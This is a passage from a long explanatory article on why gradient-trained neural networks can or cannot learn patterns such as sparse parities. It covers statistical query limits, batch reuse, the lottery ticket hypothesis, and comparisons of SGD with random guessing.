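With the second squaring stage attached, the network's output can contain a small amount of the four-switch product, even with random weights. Changing a first-layer weight then changes how well the output matches the label, so training has a slope to follow in the first layer. Barak and colleagues trained such networks on 10, 20 and 30 switches, with only two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second. All ten random initialisations reached 100% accuracy within 20,000 steps. With another squaring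 layer and slightly more neurons, the networks learned parities of up to six switches within 50,000 steps.

The bottom-up account is therefore incomplete, even for very small networks. Simple features make complex ones much easier to find when they are useful on their own. When they aren't, backpropagation can sometimes still find them, because the slope for an early weight depends on what the later layers do with its output. A layer can therefore start learning before the features below it are finished. This is still guided search, although it is as slow as other parity learning.

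### Building programs instead of listing them

A dog-head detector made from snout and fur detectors looks a little like a computer program, because it consists of small operations that each use a few inputs and pass on their results. The network that added numbers by combining sines and cosines does too. Some researchers conclude that deep learning is a form of program synthesis, meaning a search for a simple program that explains the data.

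The theoretical ideal for such a search is Solomonoff induction, a method from the 1960s that weighs every program consistent with the data and favours the shorter ones. No computer can carry it out in full, and even approximate versions take exponentially long. The proposal is that gradient descent reaches similar programs by constructing them from parts, without listing the alternatives. That would also help explain why the same network can generalise from real labels, which have a short explanation, but can only memorise random labels, which have none.

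One objection is that program synthesis is already a field of computer science, and its basic techniques include listing programs and testing each one, which is the method the proposal is meant to exclude. Another is that the claim may be too obvious to explain much, since any learner that reuses intermediate results would be expected to find simple solutions before complicated ones. Supporters reply that many people in machine learning still think of networks as curve-fitting devices whose individual weights mean nothing. Sceptics also expect the resulting programs to be less tidy than the comparison suggests. Like living things, networks might have recognizable parts with many tangled connections between them, and their solutions might be fairly simple without being the simplest.

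Supporters admit that there is no obvious point at which one program turns into another, because programs are made of separate steps whereas weights vary continuously. More importantly, there is no general explanation of why following purely local slopes should lead to a good program. One suggestion is that programs that share parts lie close together in the space of weights, with simpler ones on the path to more complex ones. The staircase theorems show that such a path exists for some artificial targets. For language and photographs, this is still a conjecture, and nobody has defined "close together" precisely enough to test it.

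## Which patterns can gradient training not find?

A staircase function gives training a clear gradient at every step, while a sparse parity with a few relevant input bits gives it a faint one. As the number of relevant bits grows, the gradient becomes too small to distinguish from noise. A bigger or deeper network doesn't solve this, because the difficulty comes from using a single average to distinguish between so many possible answers.

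### One slope and ten billion possible answers

Suppose there are 50 switches and ten of them control the bulb. There are about ten billion possible sets of ten, and each gives a different rule for the bulb. The statistical query argument shows how little one slope can reveal about which rule is right:

1. Any two of these rules are uncorrelated. If we multiply their outputs together, the switches they share cancel, leaving a product of the switches that only one of them uses. That product is +1 as often as −1, so it averages zero.
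2. With the simple loss used for the five-switch puzzle, the slope for a weight is minus the average of y × g. Here y is the state of the bulb, and g is how fast the network's output would change if the weight rose. (Squared error adds a term that doesn't involve the bulb.) Since g is the same whichever rule is right, the slope carries information only if g correlates with the right rule.
3. Uncorrelated rules behave like perpendicular directions, so Pythagoras applies. The squares of g's correlations with all the rules add up to at most the average of g², which we can set at 1.
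4. That total is a fixed budget. At most 100 rules can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with g, and at most 10,000 can have one of 0.01 or more. If N rules share the budget equally, each has a correlation of 1/√N.
5. Averaging B examples leaves a random error of about 1/√B. Except for the few rules that g happens to suit, the slope therefore looks the same whatever the answer is.

| Relevant switches (of 50) | Possible rules | Correlation if shared equally | Examples for signal to equal noise |
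|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 | 0.007 | about 20,000 |
| 10 | 10,272,278,170 | 0.00001 | about 10 billion |

A slope that responds more strongly to some rules must respond more weakly to others. In the sparse parity networks, each weight's slope responded mostly to rules that included that weight's switch, which is why the relevant weights stood out.

Computing more slopes helps, up to a point. If the error is 0.01, one slope can single out at most 10,000 rules, so covering every set of ten switches takes at least a million slopes, each suited to different rules. A large network computes that many in one step. But if 50 of 100 switches are relevant, there are about 10^29 possible rules, and covering them would take about 10^25 slopes.

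In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved that this limit applies to any network. As the number of possible rules grows, the gradient's variance across them shrinks in proportion. They also trained networks on parities in which every set of relevant switches was equally likely, so usually about half the switches mattered. The networks had ten hidden neurons per switch, more than enough to represent any of the rules. With around 30 switches, accuracy stayed at chance for as long as it was reasonable to train.

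In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) studied gradient descent with very large batches and a little random noise in each step. They proved that it can learn random parities efficiently (in time that grows at most as a fixed power of the number of inputs) only if the number of relevant switches stays fixed as the total grows. When every set of switches is equally likely to be the relevant one, their formula requires very little noise, with a variance of about 10^−30 being enough for 1,000 switches. If the same noise were in the labels instead, a program could round it away and find the relevant switches by Gaussian elimination.

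### A network that can learn anything learnable

In the same work, Abbe and Sandon also proved that SGD with one example per step can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, if it starts with a suitable network. This is compatible with their limit on accuracy, which weakens as batches get smaller and no longer rules anything out when each step uses one example.

The network Abbe and Sandon designed in *On the universality of deep learning* is in effect a computer. Some of its weights serve as memory. The rest form a circuit that reads the memory and the current example, computes what the memory should contain next, and sets the output so that the gradient step changes exactly the right weights. To learn a parity, the circuit can do Gaussian elimination and store the intermediate results in the weights. An example the network already predicts correctly produces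 no gradient, so nothing can be stored. The design uses extra random bits to stop this from biasing what the network learns. For parities, Abbe and Sandon put the size needed at about n² connections for n switches, in a number of layers that grows with log n.

Unlike in ordinary training, the starting weights here contain a complete learning algorithm, though not the answer, and the gradient only writes to that algorithm's memory. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to train networks this way. Their result shows that a proof that gradient training fails has to assume something about the network, the noise or the batches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about statistical query bounds in general, noting that ordinary mini-batch SGD uses individual examples, which can contain exact information that averages lose.

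Ordinary networks start from random weights that treat all the inputs alike. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) shows how this limits what they can learn. Reversing some of the switches throughout the data would not change how well such a network does on average, so a network that can learn one rule can also learn every version of it with some switches reversed. If those versions are nearly uncorrelated with one another, the budget argument applies to all of them, including the original.

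Adding up a list of +1s and −1s and giving the remainder after dividing by 8 is easy to describe and compute. But SGD provably can't learn this task efficiently from slightly noisy answers, even when it trains on one example at a time, if the network is fully connected and its starting weights are drawn at random from a bell curve. The proof assumes that finding a parity from noisy labels, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard. If the answer were already built into the starting weights, there would be nothing to learn.

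### When random features would do as well

A 2025 theorem shows that deep networks largely lose their advantage over methods that combine fixed, random features if training has to work on every possible distribution of inputs. This advantage is supposed to come from learning features.

If mini-batch SGD with limited-precision gradients can learn every rule in a collection, whatever the input distribution, then a weighted sum of random features would also work for nearly all of those rules. The number of features needed grows only as a fixed power of the number of training steps times the number of weights, divided by the square of the precision.

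The proof starts from the fact that an algorithm using only noisy averages over the data can do whatever limited-precision SGD does. The collection therefore can't contain too many uncorrelated rules, or SGD would fail on some of them. This means a rule drawn at random is often slightly correlated with another. Each feature is a randomly drawn rule, reversed if it gives the wrong answer on a single example. Enough of these features predict slightly better than chance that boosting, a standard way of combining weak predictors, can turn them into an accurate one.

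The number of features is modest only compared with exponential growth. The power in the proof is above 24, so the number would be astronomical for any real network. The theorem also requires the limit on precision, because SGD with small batches and precise slopes can imitate other algorithms, as in Abbe and Sandon's construction.

Still, the theorem implies that if a network's learned features achieve something that no feasible number of random features could, the same training must fail on some other distribution of inputs. The advantage of learned features depends on structure in the data, such as the simple terms of a staircase function.

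### Inputs that leak hints

Perfectly random switches, each up half the time, are an unusually hard case. Suppose each of the 50 switches is up 90% of the time. Often only one of the ten relevant switches is down, or none, so a single switch makes a visible difference. The bulb then has a correlation of about 0.08 with each relevant switch and none with the others. A few thousand examples are enough to pick out all ten, whereas perfectly random switches would require billions.

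*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the negative result to any collection of rules that are almost independent in pairs, with any standard network and loss, unless the inputs have just the right distribution. Attacks on "learning with errors", a problem used in cryptography, exploit this exception in practice by training networks on specially chosen inputs that make the gradient more informative.

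An attacker who can't choose the inputs can often compute better ones from those available. In the parity puzzle, if you multiply two examples switch by switch and multiply their labels, you get another correct example. A program could search for combinations in which most switches are up, but this would take extra computation.

### Using the same examples again

The predictions for leaps assumed that every step uses fresh examples. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) showed that using a batch just twice can let a network learn patterns that it does not learn from fresh batches of the same size.

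In one test, each input was a list of 5,000 numbers drawn from a bell curve. The label was z³ − 3z, where z is a weighted sum of those numbers, and the network had to find the weights. The average of the label times z is exactly zero, so the first slope contains no information about the weights. But each example's label affects the first step, which slightly changes the network's output on that same example. When the network trains on the same batch again, the slope therefore includes higher powers of the label. The average of the cubed label times z is 324, so the slope now contains information about the weights.

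With 15,000 examples, a single neuron learned the direction after two steps on the same batch, while one given fresh batches learned nothing. This disproved a conjecture by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz that reusing examples could give only limited help when the leap is large.

The trick doesn't work for every target. The label z⁴ − 6z² + 3 is the same for z and −z, so no power of it can correlate with z, and neither method learned the direction in a few steps. The trick also can't help with the light bulb, whose label is always +1 or −1, because squaring the label gives 1 and cubing it gives the same label back.

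*From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) notes that training on fresh examples with some other loss functions gives the same benefit as repeating examples. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) adds that the two-step explanation doesn't cover harder targets, for which theorists have to follow training over many passes.

Repetition can make a large difference in Transformers too. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained models with 35 million weights to multiply two numbers of up to a million and give the remainder after dividing by 67. Each model trained on 600 million examples in total, but the number of different examples varied:

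| Different examples | Average uses of each | Models that reached 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The models with unlimited fresh examples always answered 0, which is right about 3% of the time. Those with 10 million or fewer different examples overfitted. When models trained for longer, on 2 billion examples in total, five out of 19 succeeded with 100 million different examples, but still none did with fresh ones. Repeating only a small, randomly chosen part of the data also worked. The theorem about two-layer networks doesn't cover these models, so it is unclear whether repetition helps them for the same reason.

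### Supplying the steps in between

A more direct remedy is to give the network information about the intermediate steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with small images that each contained one straight line, sloping up or down. The network received k images at once and had to determine whether the number of downward slopes was even. Its first part gave each image a score, and its second part combined the scores.

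When the only label was the final answer, training worked for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When the first part also received the correct slope for each image, the whole network learned the task within 2,500 steps, including for three images. Measurements at the start of training showed that the final label alone was not enough because the useful part of the gradient shrank rapidly as the number of images (k) grew, until it was smaller than the noise.

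A chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its working before the answer, can provide the same kind of help if the training text shows correct working. For a ten-switch parity, the first line could give the value of one relevant switch, and each later line could multiply the previous line's value by that of one more relevant switch. Each line then combines at most two values. With 50 switches and at most nine earlier lines to choose from, there are fewer than 1,800 possible pairs for each line, compared with about ten billion possible sets of ten switches. A model that is rewarded only for the final answer still has to find useful steps for itself.

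### Proposing whole programs

In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) use no gradients on the new task. They give OpenAI's GPT-5 100 labelled examples and ask for up to five Python programs that might explain them. They run each program on another 100 examples and keep the one with the fewest errors. They don't show GPT-5 the test results, so the method doesn't improve a program in small steps.

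For comparison, they used gradient descent to train three language models, with 1 billion to 1.7 billion weights, from random starting weights on the same 200 examples. The table gives accuracy on new inputs of length 100, and its middle column shows the best of the three models. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Gradient training | Program search |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all the bits | 52.2% | 100% |
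| Parity of 3 hidden bits | 54.3% | 100% |
| Parity of 10 hidden bits | 51.3% | 100% |
| Is it a palindrome? | 51.6% | 100% |
| Do two kinds of bracket match up? | 51.5% | 100% |
| Is the number prime? | 58.8% | 100% |
| Is the number plus 47 prime? | 56.0% | 80.6% |
| Parity of a SHA-256 code | 51.0% | 50.1% |

Two hundred examples are very few for training a network from scratch, but a smaller model trained on 100,000 examples of the ten-bit parity still did no better than chance on new ones, even though it got all the training examples right.

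A few dozen examples could be enough in principle, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten bits out of 100, and 44 yes-or-no answers can identify any one of them. But Singhal and colleagues studied a restricted form of SGD that adjusts one weight at a time using rounded slopes, and proved that the number of fresh examples it needs grows with the square root of the number of possible rules. Here that square root is about 4 million, although the bound falls as the slopes become more precise.

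Program search succeeds where gradient training fails partly because a program doesn't have to become correct gradually. The search is hardly blind, though. Five random guesses would have almost no chance of finding the right set of bits among 17 trillion possible sets, so GPT-5 must have used the examples to choose its proposals. It also used knowledge of programming from earlier gradient training. That knowledge was not enough for the last task, SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data. A Python program can compute it in a line or two, but its outputs look random, so nothing in the examples suggests trying it.

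### Parts that pay off only together

The images of sloping lines show how a task can be hard even when each of its parts is easy. Suppose the second part of the network already combines the scores perfectly. If the first part improves from guessing to getting 60% of the slopes right, accuracy on a single image rises from 50% to 60%. On three images together, it rises only to 50.4%, and on ten it rises by about five millionths of a percentage point. If the first part is still guessing, improving the second part does not raise accuracy.

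Random starting weights sometimes contain a faint trace of the right combination, which is how very small networks learned a four-switch parity in two stages. With more parts to combine, the trace soon becomes too faint to detect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this one of the main weaknesses of deep learning, because it relies on local properties of the loss to reach a global goal.

A gradient measures how a small change to each weight would affect the current error if all the other weights stayed the same. When several missing parts would reduce the error only together, the gradient does not guide training towards building the first one. An engineer can build a part that is useless by itself because the plan includes another part that will need it.

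## Does training only select among patterns that chance has supplied?

When the parts of a pattern are useful only together, random initial weights may help by supplying a rough version of all of them.

According to the selection view, a network's random starting weights already contain useful patterns, and training only selects among them. Deleting some of a network's connections leaves a smaller network, called a subnetwork. Each connection can be kept or deleted, so a network with only 1,000 connections contains 2^1000 subnetworks, or about 10^301. Among so many, a few should start out well suited to almost any task. Training would then use the gradient at every step to strengthen those few and weaken the rest. Wide networks would train more reliably because they contain more candidates.

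### Winning tickets

The view grew out of research on pruning, which means deleting weights from a trained network. Engineers can often delete more than 90% of the weights without losing accuracy. But if they give the remaining small network new random weights and train it from scratch, it usually does worse than the original. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that the original initial weights can make the difference. Their procedure has four steps:

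1. Give a network random weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the weights that have ended up closest to zero.
4. Return the surviving weights to their original random values, and train the small network on its own.

Frankle and Carbin usually repeated these steps many times, deleting about a fifth of the remaining weights in each round. One of their networks, which recognized MNIST digits, had 266,000 weights. When they cut it to 21% of those weights, it reached its lowest error on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network. When they kept the same connections but used new random starting weights, it took 2.5 times as long as with the original ones, and its accuracy was half a percentage point lower. They called a subnetwork that does as well as the one with the original weights a winning ticket.

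"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" proposes that a large random network contains a subnetwork that, when trained alone, can match the full network's accuracy in no more steps. The paper also offers an untested conjecture that when the whole network trains, SGD "seeks out and trains" a well-initialised subset of the weights, and that large networks are easier to train because they have more such subsets. The experiments show what a subnetwork can do by itself, but its weights may change differently when the rest of the network is present. Evidence for the hypothesis is therefore not evidence for the conjecture, though people often treat it that way.

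The weights in the winning tickets moved further during training than the other weights did, so their initial values were good starting points rather than nearly correct. Frankle and Carbin also had to train the full network to find out which connections to keep, so the choice wasn't pure luck.

In deeper networks, the procedure worked only with a low learning rate or one that rose gradually at the start. Frankle and other researchers later tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The subnetworks in those networks could reach full accuracy only if they started from weights taken from early in training, not from the initial weights, so even the winning ticket was partly a product of training.

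### Subnetworks that work without training

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, left every weight at its random value and searched only for connections to delete. In a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50, an image network with 69 million weights, they found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights that labelled 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. With ordinary training, ResNet-34, which is about the same size as the subnetwork, reaches the same accuracy, and the full Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%.

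On CIFAR-10, the gap between the untrained subnetworks and the trained networks shrank as both got wider, and in one case it closed. Widening the full network helped even when the subnetwork stayed the same size, so the benefit came from having more connections to choose from.

The search itself used gradients, so this result supports the selection view less strongly than it appears to. Ramanujan and colleagues gave every connection a score and kept the 30% with the highest scores in each layer. They used backpropagation to find whether each neuron's input should rise or fall to reduce the loss, and they raised a connection's score if it was pushing that input the right way. The search was therefore gradient descent on the scores instead of the weights.

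The search also added information equivalent to about 61 million yes-or-no answers, because it picked one of roughly 10^18,000,000 ways to keep 20.6 million of the 69 million connections. With all its connections in place, the random network did no better than guessing.

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) proves that such subnetworks exist in general. For any target network with weights of limited size, a wide enough random network contains a subnetwork with about the same accuracy. According to *Randomly Initialized Subnetworks with Iterative Weight Recycling* (2023), later proofs reduced the extra width needed to a logarithmic factor, which grows very slowly.

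A simplified case shows why so little width is enough. Suppose several parallel connections join the same two neurons, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Keeping only 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16 gives a total weight of 0.6875. Ten connections can produce any value between 0 and 1 to within a thousandth, and 20 to within a millionth. Random weights work much the same way, because each extra connection doubles the number of possible totals.

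Deleting connections could turn such a network into any other network with the same number of neurons. It would be odd to conclude that the network contained a dog detector all along, since it contained every other detector in the same sense.

### Too many circuits, too few neurons

Selection can explain ordinary training only if the useful patterns are present while all the connections are still in place. That is unlikely for complicated patterns because the number of possible patterns is so large. There are 2^1024, or about 10^308, rules for sorting images of ten black-or-white pixels into two classes. Most of those rules are too irregular to matter, but even the simple ones are too numerous for a network to contain them all. Twenty operations that each combine two of 100 inputs can be wired in more than 10^73 ways, and a network with a trillion neurons could contain only a tiny fraction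 of them.

Some neurons in a random network probably respond to edges, because detecting an edge takes only a few suitable weights. A dog detector needs many more operations, so it is implausible that the network contains one before training, even if dog detectors are much more likely than other circuits of their size.

The existence of a subnetwork doesn't mean the gradient can find it. Defenders of the selection view can cite the untrained subnetworks, some of which recognize photographs well, and the fact that the number of subnetworks grows about as fast as the number of circuits, which is why the proofs need so little extra width. But deleting connections changes what the remaining neurons compute. In the complete network, the same neurons receive signals from many others and don't respond to dogs in particular. If their outputs have no noticeable correlation with the label "dog", SGD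 won't systematically strengthen them.

A better reply is that some weighted sum of many neurons might already separate dogs from everything else, even if no single neuron detects dogs. Gradient descent could then easily find the right sum. The same idea applies to all the weights in some very wide networks, where each weight moves so little during training that its effect on the output is almost fixed from the start. Training then amounts to choosing a weighted sum of these fixed effects. This is a form of selection, and the counting argument doesn't rule it out.

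However, selection alone can't explain how networks learn new features. Edelman and colleagues point out that on sparse parity, a method with fixed features needs around n^k examples to find the k relevant switches among n, however wide the network is. Networks that change their features can learn from far fewer examples, and making them wider can compensate for having less data.

### Paying with width, data, time or luck

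Edelman and colleagues used a statistical query bound to work out how these resources can replace one another. For training to succeed with a probability above δ, whichever switches are relevant, it must satisfy

r × T × m > ½ × δ × C

Here r is the number of weights, T is the number of steps, m is the number of examples used to estimate each gradient (leaving out logarithmic factors), and C is the number of possible sets of switches. If the left side is smaller than the right, the weights will probably follow a path that does not depend on the right answer for at least one set of switches.

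Suppose ten of 200 switches are relevant, which allows about 2.2 × 10^16 possible sets. A network with a million weights that trains for 1,000 steps, using a million examples to compute each gradient, can't be sure of more than about a 9% chance of success. Ten times as many weights, steps or examples per gradient would raise the limit to 89%. Without any of these increases, one can still repeat the training from new initial weights until a run happens to work. The inequality gives only an upper limit, and real training may do much worse.

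A wider network can need fewer examples because some neurons start closer to the answer. In an example with 51 switches, four of them relevant, each neuron starts with a weight of 1 on two random switches and tiny weights on the rest. About one neuron in 210 starts with both large weights on relevant switches. For such a neuron, training has only two more relevant switches to find, and the slopes for those two are about 0.029, compared with 0.0011 for a neuron that starts with equal weights on every switch. The signal therefore equals the noise at around 600 examples instead of 380,000.

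| Neurons | Chance that at least one starts with two relevant switches |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

A complete solution needs several such neurons. More generally, Edelman and colleagues showed that starting with s relevant switches reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about n^s, but requires about n^s times as many neurons. They proved that one gradient step from such a start can produce a subnetwork that approximately solves the puzzle. Width is a parallel search here, but only for a neuron that begins with two of the four switches, and the gradient then finds the other two.

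They also did about 200,000 training runs, using networks of 10 to 100,000 neurons and datasets of 100 to a million examples. At every dataset size, wider networks succeeded at least as often as narrower ones, apart from differences small enough to be noise. At some sizes, extra width raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. Width helped networks with ordinary initial weights too, but networks did better still when each neuron started with only two nonzero weights. On 16 real datasets from areas such as finance and health care, width and sparse initial weights also tended to help, especially when there were few examples.

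### Why width matters more when examples are scarce

Barak and colleagues found diminishing returns from extra width, which seems to conflict with these results. But their networks received new examples at every step, so even an ordinary neuron's weak signal eventually built up, and adding more neurons with equally weak signals did little to speed up learning.

When a network trains repeatedly on a small dataset, the same accidental patterns recur on every pass, so extra steps don't average them away. These patterns may hide an ordinary neuron's signal, so success can depend on having a neuron with an unusually strong one. A wider network is more likely to have such a neuron. Sparse initial weights also help, because they make the neurons differ more from one another.

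*Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about fresh data in a different task, in which networks of squaring neurons learn to imitate another network of the same kind. Having more neurons than the task required sped up the escape from the plateau only modestly.

Even with fresh data, luck can affect which neurons solve the puzzle. Edelman and colleagues trained a network of 100 neurons on a puzzle with 50 switches, five of them relevant. Each neuron started with two nonzero weights. After training, they kept only the five neurons with the largest weights, returned them to their initial values and trained them again without the other 95. The five predicted the bulb poorly at first but improved quickly, across different random seeds for the retraining. When the five started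 from new random weights instead, most attempts did not improve as quickly.

So these five neurons were unusually lucky, much like the winning tickets in image networks. But none could have contained the answer at the start, because the bulb depended on five switches and each neuron had weights on only two.

### A race between neurons

In *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, Pinson (2026) examines what makes a neuron lucky when the data are less artificial than switches. The analysis covers networks with one hidden layer that sort examples into two classes. A neuron's incoming weights point in some direction in the space of possible inputs, and training changes both that direction and the size of the weights:

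1. Neurons align. The examples that activate a neuron give it a target direction, which early in training is roughly the sum of those in one class minus the sum of those in the other. The weights turn toward it. Neurons that start in similar directions come to share a target.
2. Their growth unlocks. A neuron far from its target mostly turns and hardly grows. Once it gets close, its weights grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to the cosine of the remaining angle.
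3. They race. The neurons that grow first reduce the error, which shrinks the slopes for all the neurons with the same target. Those that arrive late stay small, and engineers can often prune them.

A modest head start can therefore make a large difference. If one neuron starts 10 degrees from its target and another starts 60 degrees from its own, and these angles barely change, the closer neuron grows a thousandfold in the time the other grows about 33-fold.

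Pinson tested this on a network with 250 hidden neurons and 200 greyscale photographs, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. When the initial weights were very small, a neuron's angle to its target before training largely predicted how large its weights would become. The growth was less clearly exponential with initial weights of a more usual size. It was even less clearly exponential with 2,000 photographs, although angles measured early in training still helped to predict the final sizes. The starting angles alone cannot predict the final sizes exactly, because the targets can move as the error falls, and a neuron that started at a large angle to its target may then be closely aligned with it.

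Chance strongly influences which neurons win this race, but the examples set the targets, and the slopes turn the neurons toward them. The winning neuron's final feature may be quite different from the one it started with.

### Extra neurons remove traps

A network can contain a winning ticket, meaning initial weights that train successfully on their own, and still fail. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) tested this in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* by training networks with four hidden neurons to copy another four-neuron network exactly. Only seven of 100 random initialisations succeeded. They then added a fifth neuron with random weights to each of the seven successful sets of initial weights and trained again. About 65% of these runs succeeded. If large networks succeeded because they held more tickets, all of them should have, since every network contained a winning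 ticket.

The fifth neuron matters because it changes the output, and therefore the slopes for the other four. In a larger network for CIFAR-10, Martinelli and colleagues restored some of the connections that pruning had removed from winning tickets. Accuracy fell when they chose the restored weights to oppose the ticket's first gradient. It did not fall when the restored weights were random, so in that network a ticket could usually still train well with ordinary weights around it.

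They also checked whether success rises with the number of subnetworks. A network of five neurons contains five different groups of four, a network of six contains 15, and a network of seven contains 35. If 90% of four-neuron networks failed and each group had an independent chance of success, the wider networks would fail 59%, 21% and 2.5% of the time. In a second copying task, with 4,000 runs at each width, failures fell far more slowly than this kind of calculation predicts, because the groups share neurons and affect one another's slopes. Treating each neuron as a separate chance, or counting only groups with no neurons in common, gave predictions much closer to the results.

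Martinelli and colleagues propose that extra neurons help mainly by removing traps, which are points where the error is still too high but no small change to the weights reduces it. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target be x₁² + x₂². If a network has only one neuron, which squares the weighted sum of its inputs, its best fit is 1.33x₁², or the same function along another direction. The average squared error is then 2.67, and no change to the weights reduces it.

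Now replace the neuron with two identical copies, each contributing half the output. The output hasn't changed and the slopes are still zero. But suppose one copy adds a little of x₂ to its weighted sum while the other subtracts the same amount:

½(1.155x₁ + εx₂)² + ½(1.155x₁ − εx₂)² = 1.33x₁² + ε²x₂²

The new term is part of the target, so the error falls. The trap has become a saddle point, with a new way down. Any slight difference between the copies puts them on a downward slope, which gets steeper as they separate. Martinelli and colleagues call these ways down escape dimensions. They review theorems showing that adding a neuron generally turns a smaller network's traps into saddle points, although some flat regions can still slow or stop training.

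They demonstrated the effect with a three-neuron network that got stuck while learning to copy a four-neuron one. They then went back to the same initial weights, split one neuron into two nearly identical copies and trained again. The wider network slowed at about the error where the smaller one had stopped. Then the two copies moved apart, and the network matched its target.

The extra neuron in this demonstration started as a near-duplicate of an existing one, so it brought no lucky pattern of its own. It helped by giving gradient descent another direction in which to lower the error. This explains how a wide network can reach a low training error, but not why it does well on new examples. It also doesn't give the probability of success, because the number of traps and saddle points doesn't show how often training will run into them.

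### Lucky beginnings

Chance is more likely to supply small patterns than large ones. In a puzzle with 50 switches, ten of them relevant, about one random pair in 27 consists of two relevant switches, so even a small network will probably have some neurons with a useful start. A network would need around ten billion neurons to have a good chance of containing one with exactly the right ten switches. The same should apply to photographs, where a random network may well contain edge detectors but is very unlikely to contain a working dog detector. Training does select, because it strengthens neurons with useful starts more than the others, and when examples are scarce, those starts can determine whether training succeeds. But the complicated features in a trained network are mostly built during training, which follows the slope of the error to develop them from much simpler ones.

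## Would random guessing find equally good networks, if it could be afforded?

Even if training builds complicated features step by step, a randomly drawn network that fits the training data might be just as good. The volume hypothesis predicts that it usually would be, because among the weights that fit the data, those that generalise take up far more of the space than those that don't. For a very small neuron, we can work out exactly how often guessing finds the right rule and how long it takes.

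### Counting the rules that fit

In a simple example, a light bulb copies the first of three switches, x₁. The neuron multiplies each switch's value by its weight, adds the results, and predicts "on" if the total is positive. We draw each weight at random between −1 and 1.

Suppose there are two training examples, both with the bulb on. In one, all three switches are up, and in the other only x₁ is up. A neuron of this kind can fit both examples in three ways. It can copy x₁, which is right, or it can follow the majority of x₁, x₂ and the opposite of x₃, or the majority of x₁, x₃ and the opposite of x₂. Each majority rule is wrong for a quarter of the possible settings. The right rule takes up 1/12 of the space of weights, and each wrong one takes up 1/16. Guess and check therefore finds the right rule more often than either wrong one, but only 40% of the time, because the two wrong ones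 together take up more of the space.

More examples change the odds. The third example below has x₁ and x₂ up, and the fourth has x₁ and x₃ up.

| Training examples | Average guesses until one fits | Share of fitting guesses with the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 40% |
| 3 | 6.9 | 57% |
| 4 | 12 | 100% |

Random guessing quickly finds a rule that fits two examples, but that rule is usually wrong. Finding one that fits four examples takes longer and always gives the right rule.

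Gradient descent finds the right rule in all three cases if it trains for long enough with a standard loss that rewards confident answers. In the first two examples, x₁ is always up, while x₂ and x₃ are each up once and down once. The slopes therefore keep raising the first weight until it outweighs the other two combined. This preference helps only because the true rule is the simple one. If the bulb followed one of the majority rules, gradient descent on the first two examples would still learn to copy x₁.

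### The first comparisons

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared SGD with random sampling on a more realistic task. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They repeated this a million times from different initial weights and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test images. Nobody could guess weights that fit 10,000 images, so they approximated the random networks with a Gaussian process and drew a million sets of labels from it.

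The two methods gave very similar results. SGD got 1.88% of the test labels wrong on average, and random sampling 1.61%. There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images, but the same few tens of them accounted for 90% of the results from both methods. Only about one labelling in 10^25 has three or fewer mistakes, so the random networks that fitted the training images must have been strongly biased toward accurate labellings, even without a gradient. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for photographs of clothing and for film reviews, and with several variants of SGD. They concluded that SGD has only a secondary effect on how well networks generalise.

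The weak point of the comparison is its approximation, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The features of those networks stay fixed during training, so the comparison leaves out feature learning. It also used tasks that fixed features can handle well.

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tried guess and check on LeNet, a small image network, with more than 10,000 weights and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. The training sets had to be tiny because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of images. Coin tosses, which only approximate random networks, would label all 16 images in a set correctly about once in 65,000 attempts, and all 32 about once in four billion.

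The guessed networks reached about the same accuracy on new images as those trained by SGD. This wasn't guaranteed, since the same network with different weights could fit the training images and still get 10,000 test images wrong. But the result depended on comparing only networks with similar losses. Chiang and colleagues point out in their slides on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, that SGD would otherwise do much better, because most of the guessed networks had higher losses.

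Peleg and Hein (2024) found in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the initial weights had also put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight from between −1 and 1, an unusually wide range. A network with such large weights gives very confident answers, so once its labels are right, its loss and the slopes are almost zero and training effectively stops.

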